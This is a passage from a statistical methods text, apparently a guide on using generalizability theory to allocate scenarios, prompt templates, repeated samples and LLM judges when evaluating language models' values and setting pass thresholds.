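| 20 × 20 × 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| 40 × 5 × 2 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 80 × 5 × 1 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

The 400 × 1 × 1 plan goes from second worst to best because its 400 scenarios now have 400 independent wordings, so wording effects average out along with scenario effects. Every error term has n′(s) in its divisor, so both coefficients approach 1 as scenarios are added, even with one wording per scenario. The 20 × 20 × 1 plan hardly changes, because it already averaged over 20 templates and its main weakness is the small number of scenarios.

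Paraphrasing each scenario individually removes the ceiling on reliability only if the prompts share nothing else that the claim is supposed to generalise over. If 400 individually paraphrased scenarios all end with the same answering instruction, and the developer's claim covers other instructions, that instruction is a single template and limits reliability however many scenarios are added. Paraphrases from one rewriting model can have the same problem if they all share its style.

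A developer with crossed pilot data can also project a plan between these two. Instead of showing every scenario under every template, the evaluation can give each of 20 templates to a different batch of 20 scenarios, for 400 scenarios with one answer each. The rule then divides the template and model-by-template components by 20 and everything else by 400:

σ²(δ) = 0.002/20 + (0.020 + 0.008 + 0.060)/400 = 0.00032

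σ²(Δ) = 0.00032 + 0.001/20 + (0.030 + 0.004)/400 = 0.000455

The generalizability coefficient is 0.97 and Φ is 0.96, both higher than in any plan with shared templates. Every model has to receive the same pairing of scenarios and templates, or the differences between pairs won't cancel in the ranking. The plan also requires writing 400 scenarios and 20 templates. The next section weighs the cost of writing them against the cost of collecting answers.

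PromptEval, a method that Didenko and colleagues describe, similarly spreads a limited number of answers over many templates. It estimated how scores on the MMLU knowledge benchmark are distributed over 100 templates, using only as many answers as two ordinary single-template runs, so each template can have been tried on only about 2% of the questions on average. PromptEval estimates the remaining results with a statistical model of questions and templates, so it relies on more assumptions than the division rule does.

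### Why extra samples soon stop helping

Only one of the seven error terms is divided by n′(r), the number of samples. With 40 scenarios, one template and one sample, that term contributes 0.060/40 = 0.0015 to a relative error variance of 0.0042, and extra samples can remove no more than that.

| Samples per prompt | Answers per model | Generalizability coefficient | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
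| 2 | 80 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 400 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.79 | 0.69 |

Adding a second sample improves reliability slightly more than adding the next eight together. In the pilot, sampling accounts for 44% of the variance of a single answer, more than any other component, but only 5% of relative error after ten samples. When a plan already has many scenarios and templates, even the second sample adds little. Going from one sample to two in the 80 × 5 × 1 plan takes 400 more answers and raises the generalizability coefficient from 0.924 to 0.931.

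Didenko and colleagues cite Leslie Kish's formula for the same effect in surveys. If an evaluator takes n answers to each scenario, and ρ is the share of variance that lies between scenarios, the variance of the average is 1 + ρ(n − 1) times what it would be if every answer came from a different scenario. For one model under one template in the example, the variance between scenarios is 0.062 and the sampling variance is 0.060, so ρ is 0.51. Ten answers per scenario therefore multiply the variance by 5.6. The 400 answers in the 40 × 1 × 10 plan estimate the average about as precisely as single answers to 72 scenarios, without counting the error from the template.

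*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) proves that, for a fixed total of T responses, using each prompt only once minimizes the variance of the estimate whenever prompts differ at all. With M responses per prompt, the variance is (M·V₁ + V₂)/T, where V₁ is the variance between prompts and V₂ the variance within them, so raising M increases the first term and leaves the second unchanged. The result assumes an unlimited supply of independent prompts, which isn't available when each prompt is a carefully written moral dilemma.

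Tests on real data show the same pattern. In Messing's simulations on MMLU, evaluations that asked each question three times under one prompt had 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of evaluations that used a decision study to allocate the same number of calls. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, the instruments are different ways of asking for a preference, such as a forced choice or an exchange rate. With five instruments and five replicates, the coefficient for a model's profile of preferences is 0.348. Ten replicates would raise it to 0.378, and the published components imply a limit of 0.42 for unlimited replicates. Ten instruments with five replicates each would raise it to 0.516.

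Repeated samples are more valuable when the evaluator wants to know how a model behaves on particular prompts. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) tests whether models respond to morally relevant changes and ignore irrelevant ones. It uses three scenarios, each with five paraphrases at five levels of severity. It draws 100 answers to every version of the ambiguous dilemmas, where the comparison depends on precision for each prompt, and only 20 to each unambiguous version, where the analysis pools the results. The design needs 10,500 answers per model. It would be a poor way to rank models on moral dilemmas in general, because with the developer's variance components, three scenarios can't give a generalizability coefficient above 0.60, however many answers are drawn.

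### The same score under two plans

Suppose one version of the developer's model chooses the sure option in 87% of its answers. The requirement is 80%, and the developer uses a one-sided 95% lower bound. Under 80 × 5 × 1, the bound is

0.87 − 1.645 × 0.037 = 0.81

and the version passes. Under 40 × 1 × 10, it is

0.87 − 1.645 × 0.069 = 0.76

and the version fails. Both plans use 400 answers and neither is biased. The second simply leaves open the possibility that its 40 scenarios and one template happened to favour caution. Of the five plans with shared templates, only 80 × 5 × 1 lets a score of 0.87 pass. The 40 × 5 × 2 plan just misses, with a bound of 0.795, even though its Φ of 0.83 would satisfy anyone who was aiming for 0.8.

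These bounds assume that the pilot's variance components are exact and apply equally to every version. A developer can avoid both assumptions by estimating the error from the 80 × 5 × 1 evaluation itself, but then has only five templates for estimating the template effects. Satterthwaite's approximation, a standard way to combine variance estimates of unequal quality, gives about 12 degrees of freedom. This raises the multiplier from 1.645 to 1.78 and lowers the bound to 0.803, so the version still only just passes. The 40 × 1 × 10 plan doesn't allow this check because it has only one template, so the developer would have to rely on the pilot.

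Before the evaluation, the developer doesn't know what the score will be. A version whose true rate is 0.87 has a 59% chance of passing under 80 × 5 × 1 and a 27% chance under 40 × 1 × 10. To raise that chance to 80%, the developer needs a more precise plan than either.

### Solving for a target

Evaluators often start with the precision they need and look for the smallest design that provides it. Stanford AIMS Lab describes using a decision study this way with a target of 0.90, and notes that facets can replace each other only up to a point.

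The first step is to turn the target into an error budget. A coefficient of at least G requires an error variance no larger than

E = σ²(m) × (1 − G)/G

For G = 0.90 in the example, E is 0.010 × 0.1/0.9 = 0.00111.

Adding scenarios doesn't reduce the template term, 0.002/n′(w), so that term alone must be smaller than E, and at least two templates are needed. For Φ, the term is 0.003/n′(w), and at least three templates are needed.

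The last step is to solve for the number of scenarios. With one sample per prompt, the requirement for the generalizability coefficient is

n′(s) ≥ {σ²(ms) + [σ²(msw) + σ²(r)]/n′(w)} / {E − σ²(mw)/n′(w)}

With five templates, the formula gives (0.020 + 0.068/5)/(0.00111 − 0.0004) = 47.3, so the evaluation needs 48 scenarios and 240 answers. For Φ, the developer uses the same formula but adds σ²(s) to σ²(ms), σ²(w) to σ²(mw), and σ²(sw) to σ²(msw).

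| Templates | Scenarios (answers) for a generalizability coefficient of 0.90 | Scenarios (answers) for a Φ of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | impossible | impossible |
| 2 | 486 (972) | impossible |
| 3 | 96 (288) | 666 (1,998) |
| 4 | 61 (244) | 189 (756) |
| 5 | 48 (240) | 126 (630) |
| 6 | 41 (246) | 102 (612) |
| 8 | 34 (272) | 81 (648) |

The smallest design that meets the ranking target has 240 answers per model, and the smallest that meets the Φ target has 612. The exact split hardly matters near the minimum, since four, five or six templates all reach the ranking target with about 240 answers. It matters a great deal close to a ceiling, where the Φ target takes 1,998 answers with three templates and adding a fourth cuts that by more than 1,200. The same happens at lower targets. Reaching a generalizability coefficient of 0.80 takes 176 answers with one template and 72 with two.

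If each scenario has its own wording and gets one answer, only the number of scenarios, n′(s), is left to choose. Relative error variance is (0.020 + 0.010 + 0.060)/n′(s), so 81 scenarios give a generalizability coefficient of 0.90. Absolute error variance is 0.125/n′(s), so 113 scenarios give a Φ of 0.90.

For a threshold, the target is a standard error, and E is its square. An 80% chance of passing a version with a true rate of 0.87 requires a standard error of 0.07/(1.645 + 0.84) = 0.028, so E is 0.00079. With shared templates, the smallest design is 142 scenarios under eight templates, or 1,136 answers. With separate wordings for each scenario, 158 answers are enough if the wordings are independent.

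Projections from published variance components sometimes require more instruments than anyone could collect. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, the variance that all instruments share is 0.0279, and the error variance of a single instrument with five replicates is 0.262. To reach a coefficient of 0.80, averaging across instruments must reduce the error variance to a quarter of 0.0279, which takes 37.5 instruments. A coefficient of 0.90 would take 84.5. The study found only four families of instrument in the existing literature. The projection also assumes that new instruments would differ from one another in the same way as the first five, but two of those five gave results that correlated at 0.99. Adding thirty more variations on a forced choice would therefore raise reliability much less than the formula predicts.

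An evaluator can also fail to reach a target by adding to the wrong facet. With the between-model variance that Noël measured for the first four models, no number of framings gives a coefficient of 0.80, because the error from items alone is more than that coefficient allows. If the models differed as much as published scores imply, about nine framings would be enough. For another model family, using the variance measured there, the number needed was ten.

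*Safety Under Scaffolding* projects in the other direction, from a design to a coefficient. Increasing the scaffolds from four to eight and the benchmarks from four to 12 would raise the coefficient from 0.251 to 0.51. The 95% interval for the starting value runs from 0 to 0.88, so the larger design could be barely useful or much larger than needed.

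## Dividing a fixed budget according to the largest source of error

The best of the five 400-answer plans used 80 scenarios under five templates, but these were only examples, and another split might have done better. The variance components show which split is best.

### Scenarios against templates

Suppose every scenario appears under every template and each prompt gets one answer, so the total number of answers is N = n′(s)n′(w). Both error variances then have the form

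a/n′(s) + b/n′(w) + c/N

Here a is the sum of the components that the projection divides by the number of scenarios alone, b is the sum of those it divides by the number of templates alone, and c is everything else. For ranking, a is σ²(ms) and b is σ²(mw). For a threshold, a also includes σ²(s) and b also includes σ²(w).

The last term is the same for every split of N answers. The first two terms change, but their product is always ab/N, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. Setting them equal gives

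n′(s) = √(N × a/b)

n′(w) = √(N × b/a)

In the developer's example, ranking has a = 0.020 and b = 0.002, so the best split of 400 answers is √(400 × 10), or about 63 scenarios, with 6 templates. For the threshold decision, a = 0.050 and b = 0.003, which gives about 82 scenarios and 5 templates. The threshold decision needs more scenarios because differences in level between scenarios count as error, whereas they cancel in a ranking. If the pilot had instead found a = 0.002 and b = 0.020 for ranking, the best split would be 6 scenarios and 63 templates.

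The exact numbers aren't critical, because using twice or half the best number of scenarios increases the sum of the first two terms by only 25%. A developer who needs both a ranking and a threshold decision can therefore use 80 scenarios and five templates for both. It can also be worth using more templates than the formula recommends, because a threshold decision requires an estimate of the template error. With 50 scenarios and eight templates, the absolute standard error rises from 3.7 to 3.9 points, but the developer has seven degrees of freedom for this estimate instead of four.

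Psychometricians worked on this problem long before language models. Sanders's *Alternative Solutions For Optimization Problems In Generalizability Theory* (1991) derives the best numbers of conditions from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and Marcoulides and Goldstein's *Maximizing the Reliability of Marketing Measures Under Budget Constraints* treats crossed designs with two and three facets. *The Optimum Allocation of Measurements in Balanced Random Effects Models* (1991) has an example that is useful for checking code. The error variance is 3.421 divided by the number of questions, plus 1.140 divided by the number of raters, plus 11.850 divided by their product. Each question–rater pair costs $80, so the $3,000 budget covers 37 pairs. The square-root rule gives 10.6 questions and 3.5 raters. Among whole numbers, 12 questions with three raters and nine questions with four raters both cost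 $2,880 and have an error variance of 0.994.

A crossed design also improves slowly as the number of answers grows. At the best split, the first two terms of the formula add up to 2√(ab/N), so quadrupling the number of answers only halves them. With 1,600 answers instead of 400, the developer's absolute standard error falls from 3.7 to 2.6 points. It would fall to 1.9 if all the error variance were inversely proportional to N.

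### Spreading templates over different scenarios

The evaluation can avoid this slow improvement because it doesn't have to use the same layout as the pilot. The pilot has to cross templates with scenarios so that the evaluator can separate template effects, scenario effects and their interaction, but the evaluation only has to average over them.

Once the components are known, the best use of an answer is usually a scenario and a template that the evaluation hasn't already used heavily. With the developer's components, 400 answers per model give:

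| Layout | Minimum detectable difference | Absolute standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 80 scenarios, all under the same 5 templates | 7.9 points | 3.7 points |
| 400 scenarios, each under one of 5 templates | 6.9 points | 3.0 points |
| 80 scenarios, each under 5 of 20 templates | 6.3 points | 3.1 points |
| 400 scenarios, each under one of 20 templates | 5.0 points | 2.1 points |

In the third layout, the developer keeps the same scenarios, writes 15 more templates and gives each scenario a different set of five, so every template appears in 20 of the 400 prompts. The template error falls to a quarter of its original value, and no other term changes.

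Templates should be assigned to scenarios at random, because otherwise the scenarios that call most strongly for caution might end up under the same template. The assignment should also be balanced, and every model must get the same prompts.

In the last layout, the developer can calculate the standard error directly from the evaluation. Each template has its own batch of 20 scenarios, so the standard error of a model's score is the standard deviation of the 20 batch averages divided by √20. This includes the error from scenarios, templates and sampling. It has 19 degrees of freedom, so the one-sided 95% multiplier is 1.73, close to the 1.645 for a known standard error. The developer still needs the crossed pilot to estimate how much a second template for each scenario would help, because in this layout σ²(s) is merged with σ²(sw), and σ²(ms) with σ²(msw).

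### When scenarios cost money

A limit of 400 answers simplifies the arithmetic but is seldom realistic. *Maximizing the Coefficient of Generalizability Under the Constraint of Limited Resources* (1989) argues that investigators are usually limited by money, time and expertise rather than by a fixed number of observations. In a value evaluation, writing good dilemmas may take the most resources. In Chandak and colleagues' study, physicians rejected 60 of 110 candidate clinical dilemmas, so each one kept required writing and reviewing more than two.

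Suppose each scenario has its own paraphrases. Let C(s) be the cost of a scenario, C(p) the cost of writing and checking one wording, and C(r) the cost of one answer. V(s), V(p) and V(r) are the variances at the same three levels. For ranking, they are σ²(ms), σ²(mp:s) and σ²(r). For a threshold, V(s) also includes σ²(s) and V(p) also includes σ²(p:s). The error variance is

V(s)/n′(s) + V(p)/[n′(s)n′(p)] + V(r)/[n′(s)n′(p)n′(r)]

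Survey statisticians have the same problem when they sample districts, then households, then people. Their solution is to set the number at each level to the square root of a variance ratio times a cost ratio:

n′(p) = √[V(p)/V(s) × C(s)/C(p)]

n′(r) = √[V(r)/V(p) × C(p)/C(r)]

The remaining budget determines the number of scenarios. If a formula gives less than 1, the evaluator uses 1. The R function *clusOpt3* does this calculation for three-stage samples, given three unit costs and either a total budget or a target precision.

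If writing scenarios and wordings costs nothing, the budget limits only the number of answers. With N answers, the error variance is [V(s)n′(p)n′(r) + V(p)n′(r) + V(r)]/N, which grows with every extra wording or sample per scenario. One wording and one sample per scenario is therefore always best, which agrees with the proof in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*.

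The answer changes when people write the scenarios. Suppose the developer pays $20 for a scenario and $2 to write and check each wording, and wants to rank five versions of the model at two cents an answer. Every version answers the same prompts, so the developer pays for a scenario once but for five answers to each prompt, which makes C(r) $0.10. With V(s) = 0.020, V(p) = 0.010 and V(r) = 0.060, the formulas give √(0.5 × 10) = 2.2 wordings per scenario and √(6 × 20) = 11 samples per wording. A budget of $4,000 would buy:

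| Wordings × samples per scenario | Scenarios | Answers per version | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 180 | 180 | 6.2 points |
| 1 × 10 | 173 | 1,730 | 4.0 points |
| 2 × 5 | 160 | 1,600 | 3.9 points |
| 2 × 11 | 152 | 3,344 | 3.7 points |
| 5 × 5 | 123 | 3,075 | 3.9 points |

Taking nine extra samples per scenario leaves the developer with only seven fewer scenarios and reduces the minimum detectable difference by about a third. Beyond that, the minimum detectable difference hardly changes from plan to plan. If the developer had 50 versions to rank instead of five, C(r) would be $1 and the best number of samples per scenario would fall from 11 to between three and four. If a language model could write and screen a scenario for three cents and a wording for two, it would again be best to use one wording and one sample per scenario.

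The same inequality that Sanders used gives the smallest error variance that a budget B can buy at the best allocation:

{√[V(s)C(s)] + √[V(p)C(p)] + √[V(r)C(r)]}²/B

The three square roots also set the proportions for dividing the budget, which here are 74% for scenarios, 17% for wordings and 9% for answers. Solving for B gives a cost of about $650 to reach a generalizability coefficient of 0.90, which allows an error variance of 0.00111.

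When templates are crossed with scenarios and writing costs money, there is no equally simple formula for how many templates to use, because each template is used with every scenario. Stanford AIMS Lab treats this kind of choice as a constrained optimization, in which the evaluator looks for the most reliable combination within each budget. A short program can calculate the cost of every combination up to a few hundred scenarios and a few dozen templates.

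Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the trade-off between adding problems and repeating runs. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems, under two prompts. Sampling variance was 0.28 times the variance between problems, so the best number of runs per problem was 0.53 times the square root of the cost of a problem divided by the cost of a run. They conclude that repeating runs is worthwhile when a problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run, where the formula gives 1. But the number of runs must be whole, and two runs beat one only when the formula gives more than √2, which requires a problem to cost about seven times as much as a run.

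Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model in that study and 23% for the most variable one. On average, models got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems, so repetition could do little to reduce the error. Value dilemmas on which models give inconsistent answers have more variation to average out. With the developer's variance components and one wording per scenario, a second sample is worthwhile in a threshold evaluation once a new prompt costs a little more than two answers.

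Zhou and colleagues also found that repeating too little or too much widened the interval only slightly. Suppose five runs would be best at the assumed prices. If problems turned out to cost ten times as much, staying with five would widen the interval by only 1.3%. If they cost a tenth as much, it would widen by 9%. For these problems, they argue, the main reason to repeat was to make it possible to estimate the components, and two or three runs were enough for that.

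### When the scenarios run out

Sometimes a developer can't add scenarios because the experts are no longer available or the benchmark is fixed. Suppose the developer has only 50 scenarios and a budget for 400 answers from one model. For a claim about scenarios of that kind in general, writing eight paraphrases of each scenario and sampling one answer per paraphrase gives an absolute standard error of 3.4 points. Sampling eight answers to a single wording gives 3.8. Using more paraphrases is better because each one also comes with a new sample, which reduces both paraphrase and sampling error. Neither plan can reduce the standard error below 3.2 points, the error from having only 50 scenarios.

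If the claim is only about those 50 scenarios, the 3.2 points no longer count. The two plans then have standard errors of 1.4 and 2.1 points, so the choice of wordings matters much more. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) shows that, in general, when an evaluator draws M items at random from a benchmark of N₀, the error from differences between items is multiplied by 1 − M/N₀. That error falls to a quarter with 150 of 200 items and to zero with all 200.

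With a fixed set of scenarios, the evaluator can sample some more than others. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that evaluations need a theory of capability, recommends Neyman allocation, which gives each question a number of answers proportional to the standard deviation of its scores. Suppose a model picks the sure option half the time on half the scenarios and 99% of the time on the rest. The first group should then get five times as many answers per scenario as the second, which reduces the sampling variance by 31% compared with equal sampling for the same total number of answers.

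The standard deviations aren't known in advance, so the paper estimates them from a small first round and then allocates the remaining answers. This can bias a value score. If the first round has three answers per scenario, a scenario on which the model picks the sure option 90% of the time will produce identical answers 73% of the time. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, the scenario gets no more answers, and its score stays at 100% (or, rarely, 0%). An evaluator can avoid the bias by using the first round only to set the allocation, then collecting at least one new answer for every scenario and calculating scores only from the new answers.

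*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) also divides a budget between tasks and repeated runs, whether or not the budget covers every task. Its framework uses disagreement between runs on the same task to bound the error, so the interval is narrower when repeats agree. The paper proves that when repeats always agree, no method's worst-case intervals can narrow at a faster rate than those of its framework.

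Messing tested what happens when an evaluation runs out of items. The data were 72,000 answers to 200 MMLU questions, from three models under five prompt templates and three temperatures, with eight repeats. Messing used them to simulate three ways to spend the same number of calls, 1,000 times each:

- the naive strategy used one template and asked each question three times;
- the standard strategy used one template and asked each question once;
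- the guided strategy let a decision study choose the numbers of questions, templates and repeats.

The naive strategy used two-thirds of its calls for repeats, which barely reduced its error. The standard strategy used every call for a new question, so its error stopped falling once it had covered all 200 and could not use further calls. The guided strategy also began with new questions but then moved to new templates, and its error fell to about half that of the standard strategy. Its 95% intervals contained the true value at least 98% of the time, slightly more often than necessary, compared with 91 to 93% for the other two strategies.

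Templates and their interaction with models made up only 2% of the variance of single answers in these data. They became important because the evaluation had already used every available question, which removed the largest source of error but did not reduce the template effects. The size of the gain may not carry over to a value evaluation, because the models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek Chat v3.1, and MMLU has an answer key. But hand-written dilemmas run out much sooner than exam questions, so a value evaluation will often have used all its scenarios too.

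### Three profiles and what to add

The largest variance component in the pilot is often not the largest source of error in the average. The table below shows three invented profiles for judging one model against a threshold, all with roughly the same total variance. Each starts from 80 scenarios crossed with five templates.

| | Scenarios dominate | Wording dominates | Sampling dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
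| Variance between scenarios, a | 0.060 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Variance between templates, b | 0.0006 | 0.010 | 0.0005 |
| Everything else, c | 0.060 | 0.100 | 0.110 |
| Largest share of the error at 80 × 5 | scenarios, 74% | templates, 84% | everything else, 55% |
| Standard error at 80 × 5 | 3.2 points | 4.9 points | 2.2 points |
| Best crossed split of 400 answers | 200 × 2 | 20 × 20 | 80 × 5 or 100 × 4 |
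| Standard error at that split | 2.7 points | 3.5 points | 2.2 points |

When scenarios are the largest source of error, the evaluator should write more of them and reuse each one less. Using 400 scenarios, each under one of the five templates, reduces the standard error from 3.2 to 2.0 points without requiring more answers. If the evaluator can't write 320 more scenarios, the 200 × 2 plan achieves part of this reduction.

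When wording is the largest source of error, the evaluator needs more templates. It is better to keep all 80 scenarios and show each under five of 40 templates, which gives a standard error of 2.5 points, than to use the 20 × 20 plan, which drops 60 scenarios. The evaluator should also check the templates themselves when their effect is this large, since a template that omits the answering instruction can produce the same pattern.

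The sampling profile is the only one in which the split of the 400 answers hardly matters, because every split divides c by 400. Reducing the error therefore requires more answers. If c is all sampling variance, collecting a second answer to every prompt lowers the standard error from 2.2 to 1.9 points. Doubling the number of scenarios would also bring the total to 800 answers but would lower the standard error to 1.7 points, so repeats are a good choice only if 80 more scenarios would cost too much.

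Messing advises finding the largest component in the pilot and adding to the corresponding facet, or adding replications if the residual is largest. Taken literally, this advice would fail for the wording profile. If c is mostly sampling, sampling is by far the largest component there, but a second sample for every prompt would double the number of answers and lower the standard error only from 4.9 to 4.7 points. The evaluator should divide each component by the planned numbers, then compare the results.

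Returns also diminish quickly in Messing's projections for a safety benchmark. Moving from one prompt and one judge to three of each, without repeats, would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the original cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would cut it by only another 3%, at 120 times the original cost.

### Rules for the number of wordings

Two other methods set the number of wordings without estimating a full set of variance components. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stopping rule. The evaluator runs an inexpensive reference model under 100 random rewordings of the prompts and uses the average score as an estimate of the true one. For each smaller number n, the evaluator draws many subsets of n rewordings and compares each subset's average with the average of all 100. The recommended number, n*, is the smallest n for which 95%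 of the subset averages are within one percentage point of the full average.

Lior and colleagues tested five models on three benchmarks and found that n* varied with both the model and the benchmark, which is further evidence against a universal number of paraphrases. They also found that Llama-3.1-8B gave a safe upper estimate of n* for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. This is encouraging for planning on a small budget, but in Messing's simulations, components from one model could be badly wrong for another.

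One weakness of the rule as a way to divide a budget is that the subsets overlap with the 100 rewordings they are compared with, which makes the rule recommend too few templates. With the developer's template components, which give a standard deviation of 5.5 points for one model, the rule would recommend about 54 templates. Getting within one point of the average over an unlimited supply of templates would take about 115. The bias is small when n* is a small fraction of 100.

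More importantly, the rule considers only wordings. Lior and colleagues say they did not study how dataset size affects the number of wordings needed. If the developer used 54 templates on 80 scenarios, the evaluation would take 4,320 answers per model, and the error from the choice of scenarios would still be 2.5 points. The rule therefore suits a claim about a fixed set of scenarios, but for a claim about scenarios in general, meeting the one-point target would use most of the budget to reduce a minor source of error.

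*Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PromptEval, a method for estimating how scores are distributed over a given pool of templates. The distribution matters to a developer who wants to know how the model behaves under the least favourable 5% of operators' prompts, which an average can't show. At each step, PromptEval picks a template with the fewest answers so far, then a question with the fewest answers among those not yet tried with that template. An evaluator can use the same procedure to spread templates over scenarios.

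With 400 answers and 100 templates, each template gets only four answers. In the developer's example, the template averages would have a standard deviation of about 17 points even if templates had no effect, so they would greatly exaggerate the differences between templates. PromptEval instead fits a model in which the log-odds of a correct answer equal a template effect minus a question difficulty, and uses it to predict the missing answers.

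Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method with 200 to 1,600 answers on three benchmarks. Even the simplest version estimated the distribution much better than plain averages. In most cases 200 answers were enough to estimate the median template's score, but the best and worst templates needed more. Templates changed the 15 open models' scores on MMLU as a whole only slightly, but within a single subject the gap between the best and worst template was around ten points for most models. An evaluator who reports a separate score for each value may therefore need more templates than one who reports only a total.

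PromptEval's statistical model isn't needed to estimate the average over templates, because the plain average of a balanced set of answers is already unbiased. It is useful for estimating the low end of the distribution, but its basic version assumes that a template shifts the log-odds of every question by the same amount. Value scenarios can break this assumption. For example, an instruction to "put safety first" might change an AI's advice about a storm but not its advice about a family quarrel. The crossed pilot contains the same scenarios under several templates, so the developer can use it to test the assumption before relying on the predictions.

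## When a language model scores the answers

So far the health agency's models have picked one of two programmes, which a script can score. Callers to an advice line would get prose instead. To score prose answers, the agency needs a way to tell whether, for example, three paragraphs about a flood recommend the sure option. Evaluators usually use another language model for this, called the judge (j). Two judges may score the same answer differently, so judges are a further facet with their own error terms.

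### What a judge adds to the error

Suppose several judges each score every answer once, and the agency uses one fixed template. The error variances become:

σ²(δ) = σ²(ms)/n′(s) + σ²(r)/[n′(s)n′(r)] + σ²(mj)/n′(j) + σ²(msj)/[n′(s)n′(j)] + σ²(e)/[n′(s)n′(r)n′(j)]

σ²(Δ) = σ²(δ) + σ²(s)/n′(s) + σ²(j)/n′(j) + σ²(sj)/[n′(s)n′(j)]

The judge components have these meanings:

- σ²(j): some judges are more lenient than others towards every model.
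- σ²(mj): some judges score a particular model higher than other judges do, across all scenarios.
- σ²(sj) and σ²(msj): judges differ on particular scenarios, either for all models or for one.
- σ²(e): a judge scores one particular answer unusually, or gives a different verdict when it runs again.

All judges score the same answers, so extra judges don't reduce σ²(r), the chance variation in what the model writes.

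Using a single judge puts a ceiling on the generalizability coefficient and Φ, just as using a single template does, because the formula divides the model-by-judge component, σ²(mj), only by the number of judges. With one judge, the generalizability coefficient approaches σ²(m)/[σ²(m) + σ²(mj)] as scenarios are added. For Φ, the denominator also includes σ²(j).

Suppose the agency keeps its earlier components, σ²(s) = 0.06, σ²(ms) = 0.02 and σ²(r) = 0.10. A pilot with several judges adds σ²(j) = 0.002, σ²(mj) = 0.001, σ²(sj) = 0.004, σ²(msj) = 0.004 and σ²(e) = 0.02. With one answer per scenario, these invented figures give:

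| Plan | Minimum detectable difference | Absolute standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 scenarios, two-option answers, no judge | 6.8 points | 3.0 points |
| 200 scenarios, one judge | 11.5 points | 6.4 points |
| 1,000 scenarios, one judge | 9.4 points | 5.7 points |
| Unlimited scenarios, one judge | 8.8 points | 5.5 points |
| 200 scenarios, three judges | 8.6 points | 4.4 points |

The model-by-judge component is the smallest of the eight, but with 200 scenarios and one judge it makes up 58% of the relative error. Three judges on 200 scenarios give less relative error than one judge on any number of scenarios.

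Zhu points out that evaluators who use one judge with one prompt cannot estimate the judge's variance component separately. The component σ²(mj) merges with σ²(m), so this error is as hard to see in the data as the error from using a single template. Anand calculated that evaluators who resample only the questions get error margins 1.3 to 2.8 times too small.

The evaluator could treat the judge as fixed, which counts σ²(mj) as signal. The result would then describe how cautious each model is according to that judge's scores. An agency rarely wants to make that claim, because its callers won't interpret the advice as the judge does.

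### How high the ceiling is

Anand measured the ceiling with 42 systems, nine judges and four sets of open-ended questions. Each judge scored each answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5, for about 350,000 verdicts. At first, the service that passed on the requests was caching responses, so 99.8% of the repeated verdicts were exact copies, which would have made the judges look perfectly consistent.

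Six of the judges were current models from two developers at three levels of capability. The other three were a deliberately weak model, an older model and a copy of one of the six served through another provider. The table gives the upper limit on the generalizability coefficient with one judge and the number of judges needed to reach 0.8 with 30 questions and three verdicts per answer from each judge.

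| Question set | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed, from the nine | Judges needed, from the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.60 | 0.80 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 7 | 3 |
| Questions selected to separate systems | 0.75 | 0.93 | 2 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.79 | 0.92 | 2 | 1 |

A ceiling follows from the algebra, but its height depends on which judges the evaluator would accept, so a published coefficient is hard to interpret without a description of the judges. The six-judge column is the more useful guide because it excludes the weak and outdated judges, which disagree more with the rest and which few evaluators would choose today.

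The ceilings are also imprecise. For MT-Bench with the six current judges, the 95% interval runs from 0.68 to 0.87. The minimum detectable difference is estimated much more precisely, with an interval of about ±7%, so Anand treats it as the main result.

The ceilings are probably too high for an evaluator who wants to compare models, because part of the variance between the 42 systems comes from their prompt configurations rather than the models. When Anand treated the model alone as the object of measurement, the nine-judge ceiling fell from 0.60 to 0.40 on MT-Bench and from 0.71 to 0.57 on AlpacaEval 2. Someone evaluating values can't reuse these figures and needs a separate pilot with several judges.

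Averaging scores across judges reduces the disagreement between them about as much as the formula predicts. Anand combined judges into groups of two and three, and the model-by-judge variance of the group averages was between 0.93 and 1.11 times the predicted value. But the judges have to be different models, because serving the same model through two providers produced only 1.4 to 5.0% of the disagreement that separate models produced.

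For a fixed number of verdicts, it was never best to have a judge score the same answer more than once. With 120 verdicts per system on MT-Bench, the most precise plan had four judges each score the answers to 30 questions once. With 1,080 verdicts per system, it had ten judges each score the answers to 108 questions once.

### Rubrics and pairwise comparisons

Changing the judge's instructions can raise the ceiling with little extra effort. Anand scored the same MT-Bench questions under a generic rubric with a 0-to-5 scale and under the benchmark's own instructions, which use a 1-to-10 scale and supply reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. On matched data from eight judges, the ceiling was 0.62 with the generic rubric and 0.80 with the benchmark's instructions, and the number of judges needed for a coefficient of 0.8 fell from 18 to three.

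The comparison doesn't show which of the changes helped. A value dilemma has no reference answer, so value evaluations may get only part of the gain. Evaluators can still describe exactly what earns each score. For the agency, "Does the advice tell the caller to choose the programme with the certain outcome?" leaves a judge much less to interpret than "How cautious is this advice?"

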